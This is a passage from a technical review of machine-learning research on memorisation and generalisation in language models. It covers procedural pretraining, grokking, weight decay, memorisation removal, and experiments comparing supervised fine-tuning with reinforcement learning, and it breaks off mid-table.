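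The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed rare documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and I(x) scores for questions that only looked similar mostly did not correlate. The evidence that these models learned from procedures is therefore fairly good. It is less clear how widely the procedures apply, because the researchers chose types of question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

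### Learning procedures before language

If procedures matter more than answers, a developer could start by training only on procedural data, which is the output of simple programs. One program might generate 7 3 7 5 as the input and the same list without repeats, 7 3 5, as the target. Another might generate nested brackets, which force the model to track which ones are still open. The sequences contain no facts about the world, and a program can produce new sequences indefinitely, so storing them is of little use.

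Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first tried this on two-layer transformers in *Procedural Pretraining*. Training on brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the best training sequences, so it came from the order of the symbols. The wrong procedure could also do harm. Training a model to remove repeats cut its accuracy on ten-digit addition (written with the digits reversed) from 76.4% to 44.6%.

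They then trained larger models on ordinary corpora. A model trained first on 2.1 million procedural tokens needed only 55% of a 655-million-token web corpus to reach the same loss as a model trained on the whole corpus without them. The corresponding figures were 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. Gains continued in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Two earlier methods had smaller reported gains, measured in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). Hu and colleagues (2025) lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model by about 2% by training it on brackets first. Lee and colleagues (2026) lowered a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 5.7% using neural cellular automata, grids of symbols that a random neural network updates step by step.

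Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, doubt that the extra stage is worthwhile. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement from cellular automata, then changed the random starting values of the token vectors. Both models improved, but the one without the extra stage improved more, which closed the gap. Adding synthetic data to a fixed amount of text helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with 1 billion. When total compute was fixed, training on natural language alone never gave a worse validation loss, even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them.

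The models also lost what they had learned in the first stage once training moved on to natural language. Mixing in the synthetic data throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve their language modelling.

The two papers test somewhat different things. Stern and colleagues did not use the sorting and list-merging data that worked best for Jiang and colleagues, and they measured loss on web text, not on code or mathematics. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the benefit came only from the scale of the starting weights. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit, but that does not show how a better-tuned baseline would have done. The compute-matched comparison is more convincing for ordinary web text, but the question is still open for reasoning, because Jiang and colleagues' algorithmic tests were in-distribution and a lower loss on text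 need not mean better reasoning. Richer data may be more useful. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a generator that supplies worked reasoning and answers that external solvers can check.

### Reasoning data in pretraining

Developers normally add worked solutions in bulk only after pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) included them in pretraining itself. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, and reasoning data made up 20% of the mixture for every model except the baseline. One source was a large, varied collection of questions and answers in mathematics, code and science. The other was a smaller set of carefully chosen long solutions, which they also used to fine-tune every model in the table.

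| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 26.6% |
| None, but twice as much SFT | – | 34.0% |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large, varied set | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both sets | 64.1% | 51.0% |

The two columns use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column. After reinforcement learning, the model that had seen both sets averaged 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the baseline. On AIME 2024 it scored 45.2%, compared with 12.3%, which fits the view that reinforcement learning needs earlier exposure to build on.

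Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the models with early reasoning data also saw much more reasoning data in total. Reasoning data made up a fifth of their 1 trillion pretraining tokens, or 200 billion, and they received the fine-tuning as well. The 4.8 million fine-tuning examples would come to less than 160 billion tokens even if each filled the 32,000-token limit. Doubling the fine-tuning narrows the difference in total reasoning data but probably doesn't remove it.

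The baseline may also have got worse during post-training. Its average on two broad exams fell from 47.1% to 38.9%, although the prompts changed too. More than half of the large set was mathematics, so the models had trained on many questions of the type in the benchmarks. The gains are large enough to matter in practice, but they do not show whether the models learned to reason about unfamiliar problems.

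### Grokking and weight decay

Weight decay limits storage through the training objective. It adds a penalty on the size of the parameters, so that training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\lambda$ sets the price of large ones. The penalty still matters after the model has fitted its training data and $L$ is close to zero.

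This can lead to grokking, in which a network gets its training problems right early on but new problems only much later. Power and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022). The standard example is modular addition, such as adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It had memorised them after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its loss on the remaining sums fell sharply only after more than 9,000.

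By then the network was using a general procedure. It had arranged the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours, and added them as angles. For $w = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ a whole number, it used the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and its counterpart for sines. It then scored each possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder, and added up the scores for several values of $k$. The procedure had developed gradually while the network still relied on stored sums. The late improvement came when weight decay removed those sums.

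Varma and colleagues (2023) explain the change by how much weight each solution needs. A table needs more weight for every sum it stores, while the circular procedure needs about the same amount however many sums it covers. With enough training sums, the procedure needs less weight than the table, so training favours it. As this explanation predicts, networks that had grokked went back to memorising after further training on a much smaller set. It is less clear how much grokking matters for large language models, which see most of their pretraining text only a few times.

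Even after grokking, a model may not be able to use everything it knows. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on invented facts and on conclusions drawn from them. Comparison questions were about, for example, which of two people was older. Composition questions required chaining two facts, such as who Ann's mother is and where that person was born, to find the birthplace of Ann's mother. Some facts appeared in training but were never used in a conclusion. After very long training, the models could use these facts to compare people, but could not compose them.

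The difference comes from where the model looks up each fact. In a comparison, it can look up both ages at once, in the same layers. In a composition, it must identify the mother in the lower layers before looking up her birthplace in the upper ones. A fact that appeared only by itself is stored in the lower layers, because nothing in training required a second copy higher up. When the researchers made the layers share weights, the models did better on these compositions.

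Writing the steps down also avoids this problem, because the model can then start each lookup afresh. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 512 facts, each giving the result of applying one of 8 relations to one of 64 entities. Every fact appeared on its own, and some also appeared in written chains. The model was then tested on chains that included facts it had seen only on their own. Training on a mix of single facts and chains gave better results than training on either alone.

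Surprisingly, training on longer chains generally required a larger share of single facts. A long chain gives the model more practice in combining facts, but it also uses more of the training budget, and the model still has to learn the facts left out of the chains. The trend also appeared in a simplified model that Huang and colleagues could analyse mathematically.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

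Weight decay can also remove items that the model should store. For instance, a model can form "jumped" by following a rule, but it has to memorise "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when a network can both learn a rule and memorise individual items.

In their model, each example is a list of random numbers with the label +1 or −1. A hidden rule determines most of the labels, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ are assigned at random, so the network can only memorise them. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. After training, the network should apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels of the training examples.

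A single-layer network cannot do both well. A very wide network can, even if only its last layer is trained. Two numbers describe such a network here: $\mu_1$, the strength of its linear part, which learns the rule, and $\mu_\star$, the strength of its nonlinear part, which can store exceptions. For squared-error loss, the weight decay that gives the best accuracy on new examples is

$$\lambda_{\text{best}} = B\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2, \qquad\text{with}\quad B = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

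If this comes out negative, the best choice is a penalty that shrinks towards nothing.

If 10% of the labels are random and $\mu_1^2 = 1$, the first term is about 0.94. When $\mu_\star^2$ is also 0.94, the best weight decay is zero, and the network recalls every exception while learning the rule as well as this method allows. When $\mu_\star^2 = 0.3$, it can learn the rule equally well only with a weight decay of 0.64, which makes it recall only some of the exceptions. When $\mu_\star^2 = 2$, it recalls them all but learns the rule less well. If half of the labels were random, the first term, and so the $\mu_\star^2$ needed to achieve both, would rise to about 5.3.

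With large amounts of data, even the balanced network needs four times as many examples to halve its error on the rule, whereas an ideal learner would need only twice as many.

Networks may do better when all their layers are trained. Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers on correctly labelled cats and dogs, plus 1,228 cars with random labels. They then froze everything except the last layer and varied its weight decay. At the weight decay that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs, a four-layer network still recalled every car's label. A two-layer network had to lose some of the car labels to reach its best accuracy. A network can therefore memorise exceptions without applying the rule less accurately, although these tasks never required it to combine the rule with what it had memorised, as language models often must.

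### Repeated passages and skipped tokens

Some of the text that models memorise is of no use to them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Models trained on the deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

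Deduplication misses passages that differ slightly, and a model can still memorise text that it sees many times for other reasons. The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), leaves some tokens out of the loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $G$ is the set of tokens that count. If the loss skips one token in four, a 100-token passage has about 25 tokens that the model never trains on. The preceding words determine which tokens it skips, so every copy of the passage has the same gaps. To recite the passage, the model must guess the missing tokens from context. If it gets each of them right 80% of the time, it will get all 25 right only $0.8^{25}$, or about 0.4%, of the time.

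Skipping tokens this way prevents word-for-word recitation, but a model can still learn a fact or a shortcut from the remaining tokens. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) instead skips tokens to focus training on those from which the model still has most to learn, which it identifies with a reference model. Models trained this way on mathematical text did better on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on every token, but those benchmarks don't measure memorisation.

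### Separating memory from reasoning

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed building a "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a few billion parameters that gives up most encyclopaedic knowledge but keeps the ability to reason, use tools and look things up. He argued that stored knowledge can hold a model back by tying it too closely to its training data.

One way to move towards this is to store facts outside the main network. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models to look up facts in a database, and left the retrieved values out of the loss so that the models would be less likely to memorise them. Pouransari and colleagues, in *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories* (2025), kept rarely needed knowledge in a large bank of extra parameters. For each input, a model with 160 million parameters loaded another 18 million from the bank, and performed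 about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead tried to remove memorised text from a finished model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Many inputs depend on general-purpose directions, so these have high curvature on average. A direction that serves one memorised passage strongly affects the loss on that passage but hardly affects it on other text, so its average curvature is low.

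The researchers split the weight matrices in three late layers into components and ranked them by estimated curvature. They kept the highest-ranked components, which together made up 60% of the total estimated curvature, and deleted the rest. The edited model kept the following shares of its original accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
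| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit left logical reasoning almost intact, which supports Karpathy's idea. But the edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, and it impaired recall of rare facts far more than recall of common ones. Merullo and colleagues also warn that the memorised passages may return with further training.

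The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but ended with 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. The model may have stored sums as facts, which the edit removed along with other memorised material. Or it may calculate with precise mechanisms used only for numerical problems, which would also have low average curvature. The separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds that *Modular Arithmetic* found in OLMo 2 favour the second explanation, at least in part. If so, the edit separates widely used components from narrowly used ones, including some that carry out reasoning.

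Developers may not be able to remove knowledge and leave reasoning untouched, partly because reasoning often starts from facts, as carrying does from single-digit sums. Even a model that relies on a database needs enough knowledge to look up the right entry. Tighidet and colleagues' models made more mistakes about invented subjects than about familiar ones, even though the text supplied the necessary facts. A small core with good access to external facts might still work well, but it would probably have to retain a lot of common knowledge.

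## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Experiments suggest that the difference in how well models generalise after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) depends mostly on which solutions a model trains on and how long it trains, and less on the loss. The popular summary that SFT memorises and RL generalises comes from the title of a paper published in January 2025, before these experiments.

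### The original experiment

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images. They first gave it a little SFT so that it would follow the answer format, then continued from there with either more SFT or RL, using about the same amount of compute for each.

The first task was a card game called GeneralPoints. The model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king can give 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 = 24. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needs a different equation, such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 = 24. The prompt always states which values apply.

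In the second task, V-IRL, the model follows written instructions to navigate real city streets. It learns to turn by compass direction ("northeast") and is tested on relative directions ("slightly right"). Both tasks have a text version and an image version. Other tests keep the rules fixed but change what the model sees. The model trains on black cards and is tested on red ones, or trains on routes in New York and is tested on routes around the world.

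| Test conditions | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes around the world | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

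The two rows on new directions count single steps, and the other rows count whole problems. The world benchmark has only 18 routes, so its percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, SFT broadly kept up with RL under the training conditions, except when the cards were images, where it stayed below about 30% at every learning rate they tried. SFT also made the model worse at reading the cards, while RL made it better. They suspect that SFT neglected the few tokens that name the cards because the tokens of the calculation far outnumber them.

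A model that solves new hands but treats every king as 10 has learned a shortcut, so "memorises" is not quite the right word for its failure. The word doesn't quite fit the navigation failures either. Choosing at random among the six permitted actions would be right about 17% of the time, so a model that scores 1.3% is probably still answering in the old format, and may still be able to work out the right move.

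RL also had an advantage in the comparison. During RL, the model could try each card problem up to five times and received feedback from a checker on what was wrong after each attempt. The SFT data contained only perfect first answers, although the test also allowed repeated attempts. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL improved accuracy under the new card values by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. RL therefore hardly generalised on this task without the chance to revise. They also tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but accuracy under the new values still fell. They concluded that the fault lay in SFT itself and not in its data, but this part of their claim has since held up least well.

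Every RL run failed without the initial SFT, because the base model gave rambling responses in which the checker could not find an answer to score. RL also failed when it started from a model that had been through far too much SFT and scored below 1% on the new directions.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a larger shift than a changed card value, from mathematics to other subjects. They tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that those trained with RL carried their gains over more consistently than those trained with SFT. But the models differed in many other ways, so they also ran a controlled experiment, training two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. The SFT version was trained to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, while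 the RL version was trained using GRPO with a reward for the right answer.

| Average of four benchmarks | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 as RL's average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

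SFT on mathematics did improve other reasoning, by about 15 points. But it lowered the score in the last row, which covers tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions. Accuracy at following instructions, for example, fell from 69.2% to 42.3% with SFT and was 70.0% with RL. This drop looks more like forgetting than a failure to generalise reasoning.

Huan and colleagues summarise carry-over with a transferability index. For each group of benchmarks they average the relative gains and then divide by the gain in mathematics:

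$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100\cdot\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R = \text{mean}\left(\frac{\text{new score} - \text{base score}}{\text{base score}}\right).$$

The index is unreliable when the gain in mathematics is small, so the plain scores are a safer guide. A second SFT model, trained on solutions written without long thinking, averaged only 32.3% in mathematics. Its index for other reasoning is +742, compared with +80 for RL, although RL scored higher. Its index for the tasks that need little reasoning is −250, compared with −41 for the first SFT model, which lost more accuracy on them.

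The paper attributes the forgetting to drift. SFT changed the model's token probabilities much more than RL did, and altered many words that had nothing to do with the task. RL mainly affected words such as "But" and "So" that connect steps of an argument. A second measure, of how far the model's internal representations moved, supports this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the distance was almost the same for SFT (38.2) and RL (36.9), although accuracy differed by 32 points.

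Both versions used the same questions, but SFT copied another model's solutions while RL learned from the model's own attempts. Because the solutions differed as well as the loss, the experiment can't show that the loss caused the difference in results. Ren and colleagues (2026) later revisited the setup and found that SFT on long chains of thought can improve reasoning in other domains, depending on the length of training, the quality of the data and the strength of the base model.

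### Out-of-distribution accuracy during training

Chu and colleagues mostly compared models at the end of training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reproduced their result in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* and then looked at what happened during training. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks: the card game, navigation, and a matrix task in which the model learns to find a matrix's rank and is tested on determinants.

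Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose early in SFT and then declined. In the card game, it peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. In one run, 80% of the model's steps at checkpoint 10 had the wrong format, and it solved nothing under the new card values. By checkpoint 50, format errors had practically disappeared and accuracy was 12.4%. By checkpoint 100, accuracy had reached 17.1%, so the model was getting better at the arithmetic even after it had learned the format. Later, accuracy under the new values fell while accuracy under the training values continued to rise.

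RL after SFT recovered much of the lost accuracy but never exceeded the earlier peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores out-of-distribution ability instead of creating it. Researchers separately dispute whether RL can take a model beyond its base abilities, and this experiment addresses that question for only one training recipe.

The peak somewhat overstates SFT's performance. Each test had 234 problems, so an accuracy of 17% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and choosing the best of many checkpoints tends to pick one that scored well partly by chance. A developer would also need an OOD test to find the peak, because the ordinary training and test losses keep improving after it. The OOD loss is also misleading, since in the run above it rose from 0.43 at checkpoint 30 to 0.72 at checkpoint 100 while OOD accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.1%. Jin and colleagues explain that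 the model was assigning more probability to a king being worth 10, which raises the loss sharply, but was also more likely to find a correct equation when it did use the new value.

RL could repair Llama only if it started from a checkpoint between roughly 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved about 40% to 80% of the training problems, so RL had a useful mix of successes and failures to learn from.

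Jin and colleagues also point to problems that have several right answers. If the SFT data give 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 as the solution to a hand, the loss lowers the probability of 10 × 3 − 6 × 1, which is equally correct, whereas a checker accepts both.

### Matching the amount of data

Hou and colleagues asked whether SFT had been given a fair amount of data. In their RL run, the model made eight attempts at each question, whereas SFT normally uses one solution per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning, and reasoning in Chinese and Indonesian. RL raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they used solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B and from the RL-trained model.

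| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | General reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| SFT, one solution per question, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per question, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 solutions, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 solutions, from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 solutions, 90% RL-trained and 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| RL | 43.8 |

The total of 138,000 solutions matches the number of attempts in the RL run. About 39,600 of them were correct and 98,600 had a wrong final answer. SFT on the correct solutions alone came close to RL, and adding the wrong ones made it match RL. SFT teaches the model to imitate every token of a wrong solution, but this may have helped because the intermediate steps were mostly sound. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade a sample of the wrong solutions, and the models rated the intermediate steps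 correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones did not improve the result (43.4 compared with 43.7).

The benefit came from more distinct solutions, not more computation. Three passes over the 39,600 correct solutions took nearly as much compute as one pass over all 138,000 but gave worse general reasoning.

More data did not always help, however. SFT on one solution for each of the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved during RL gave better general reasoning than SFT on a larger set that also included questions it had never solved. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason, based on a vision experiment. GRPO in effect skips questions on which every attempt fails, while SFT trains on them. Lu and colleagues sorted pictures by how often a model could name the object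 in eight attempts, then ran SFT on equal-sized sets. After training on pictures it always got wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 78.3% to 85.3% on ordinary photographs but fell from 57.3% to 43.3% on artistic renditions. After training on pictures it sometimes got right, it reached 85.5% and 58.7%. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalised better than RL. The effect was much weaker when the task was to locate an object, and neither task needs many steps of reasoning.

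These results show at most that SFT can match RL. SFT's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of the uncertainty from the test questions alone, since each average has a standard error of about 0.4. Variation between training runs would add more uncertainty, but Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5, and the best share of Qwen3-14B data was 50%, compared with 10% on the first model.

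About 70% of the earlier gap between RL and either version of SFT on one solution per question comes from MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1%, when guessing would give about 10%. The model was probably failing to give its answer in a form the grader accepted. On the other ten benchmarks, SFT trails RL by much less, averaging 41.7 with Qwen3-14B solutions and 43.2 with solutions from the RL-trained model, compared with 44.7 for RL.

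### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more ways of solving problems. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods, from factoring to the pigeonhole principle. A few were very common and many were rare. Their RL run used 137 of the 138. A dataset with eight solutions per question from the RL-trained model covered 132, compared with 101 for a dataset with one solution per question.

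To test the explanation, they generated more solutions with the RL-trained model, kept only those that used common methods, and trained a model on them. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. A model trained on the unfiltered data used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. So removing rare methods from the training data reduced the model's success with them more than how often it tried them. This supports a causal link, but a language model assigned the labels, and on this benchmark a correct method can still end in an answer the grader rejects.

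They also prove a result for a one-layer network and a single training update. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to a different clue in the question, and $p$ is the share of a question's SFT data that uses a given answer. On test questions that contain only one clue, the trained network behaves as follows:

- After SFT, its error is at most of order $1/K^3$ if $p \ge 1/\log K$ for the answers tested.
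- After SFT, it is right at most half of the time if $p \le 1/K$ for those answers.
- After RL, its error is of order $1/K^3$ for every answer.

The reason is that SFT strengthens each answer in proportion to how often it appears, whereas the RL reward counts all correct answers equally. If $K$ is 100, an answer with a share of about 22% is well covered, and one with a share of 1% is badly covered. The proof is a better explanation of why SFT misses rare methods than of why more data helps. Shares add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ of the $K$ answers can be well covered, and a larger sample from the same source contains more rare solutions but does not increase their share.

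### Repairs to supervised fine-tuning

If SFT learns too much from solutions that the model finds unlikely, one repair is to reweight the tokens. Suppose the model gives the next token of a solution, $y$, a probability $p$. Differentiating the SFT loss gives

$$-\nabla \log p = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

An RL update that paid a reward of 1 for producing $y$ and 0 for anything else would, on average, have the gradient $-\nabla p$. SFT is therefore like RL with a reward of $1/p$, which is 2 for a token with a probability of 50% and 1,000 for one with a probability of 0.1%. Dynamic fine-tuning cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

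$$L_{\text{dynamic}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(p_\theta(y_t)\big)\,\log p_\theta(y_t),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability of token $t$ given the question and the earlier tokens, and sg means that training treats the weight as a constant.

SFT pushes up the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Dynamic fine-tuning pushes it up with strength $p(1-p)$.

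| Probability of the correct token | Push from SFT | Push from dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Dynamic fine-tuning thus learns most from tokens to which the model assigns intermediate probabilities, much as RL learns only from questions that the model sometimes solves. The results of Lu and colleagues on hard examples support this idea indirectly, since they removed whole examples and did not reweight tokens. However, the method can hardly teach anything to which the model assigns a very low probability. If the model has only a 1% chance of reading a king as 13, training on a hundred solutions that do so will barely change how it reads kings.

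A different repair limits how far SFT can change the pretrained weights. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are the input directions that the matrix responds to, the columns of $U$ are the output directions it produces, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the strengths of the connections between them. Jin and colleagues took models after SFT and put back either the singular values or the directions from the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy. Putting back the singular values made almost no difference, while putting back the directions restored OOD accuracy in Llama but somewhat reduced accuracy on the training task. The directions had less effect in Qwen.

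They then penalised rotation of the leading directions during SFT. One natural way to write such a penalty is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle through which training has turned the $i$th leading direction, and $\lambda$ sets the price of turning it. With the top 512 directions penalised, OOD accuracy was nearly always higher than in ordinary SFT, and accuracy on the training task was similar. This was a first test, and the mechanism is unclear. In a weight matrix that Jin and colleagues examined, the directions had turned just as far from the base model after RL as after SFT, so the amount of rotation alone can't explain why one model does better. The penalty may help simply because it keeps the model near its starting point, as stopping earlier would.

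On-policy distillation changes the source of the text. In ordinary SFT the student learns from solutions that a teacher wrote, so it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Here the student writes the solution and the teacher grades each token. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid X)}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p_\theta(Y_t\mid X,Y_{<t})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(Y_t\mid X,Y_{<t})}\right].$$

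If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, that token adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the loss, and training makes it less likely. If both give a token the same probability, it adds nothing. Unlike an outcome reward, this loss gives separate feedback on every token, though the feedback is only as good as the teacher.

Hou and colleagues' review of the field reports that on-policy distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT and uses data and compute more efficiently than RL. The review cites *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) by Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab. In later versions of the method, one model acts as both teacher and student. However, less forgetting does not by itself mean that a model is better at solving unfamiliar problems, and a student that imitates its teacher's token choices can also learn the teacher's shortcuts.

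### Separating the loss, the data and the model's own attempts

Hou and colleagues' results roughly separate the effects of the training method, the source of the solutions and their number. SFT on 138,000 solutions from the RL-trained model scores within 0.1 points of RL, so the SFT loss does not prevent a model from generalising when it has suitable solutions. The source of the solutions matters far more. Using solutions from the RL-trained model instead of Qwen3-14B adds 3.8 points with one solution per question and 7.0 with 138,000 solutions. Increasing the number of solutions also helps, but mostly when the source is good, adding 5.0 points for solutions from the RL-trained model and 1.8 for those from Qwen3-14B.

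The loss does seem to affect what happens when training goes on too long. With GRPO, the model stops learning from a question once all eight attempts at it succeed. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the particular solution in its data over other correct ones, which may contribute to the decline that Jin and colleagues observed.

The value of training on a model's own attempts is harder to isolate. Solutions from the RL-trained model resemble what the student would write, because both models come from the same base model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting. But the RL-trained model's solutions also differ from Qwen3-14B's in style and answer format, and part of the 7.0 points may come from those differences. A cleaner test would keep the teacher fixed and compare ordinary SFT on its solutions with on-policy distillation.

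The best SFT result matched RL, but its training data came from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same questions. A developer would therefore still have to run RL first. When the same amount of data came only from the stronger Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 36.7, closer to the untrained model's score than to RL's.

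## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The solutions that let SFT match RL in Hou and colleagues' experiment came from a model trained with RL, so the experiment doesn't show how that model learned to find them. RL may have taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For familiar kinds of mathematics problem, the evidence mostly supports the second explanation. RL can extend a model's abilities to problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but so far it seems to do this by improving methods the model already had and helping it choose better between them.

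### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, then ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

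The base model also gave the RL-trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical ones, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not add new ones. Distillation did add some, since a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every $k$.

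The paper's most informative experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| GRPO updates | Same collection, pass@1 | Same collection, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
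| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

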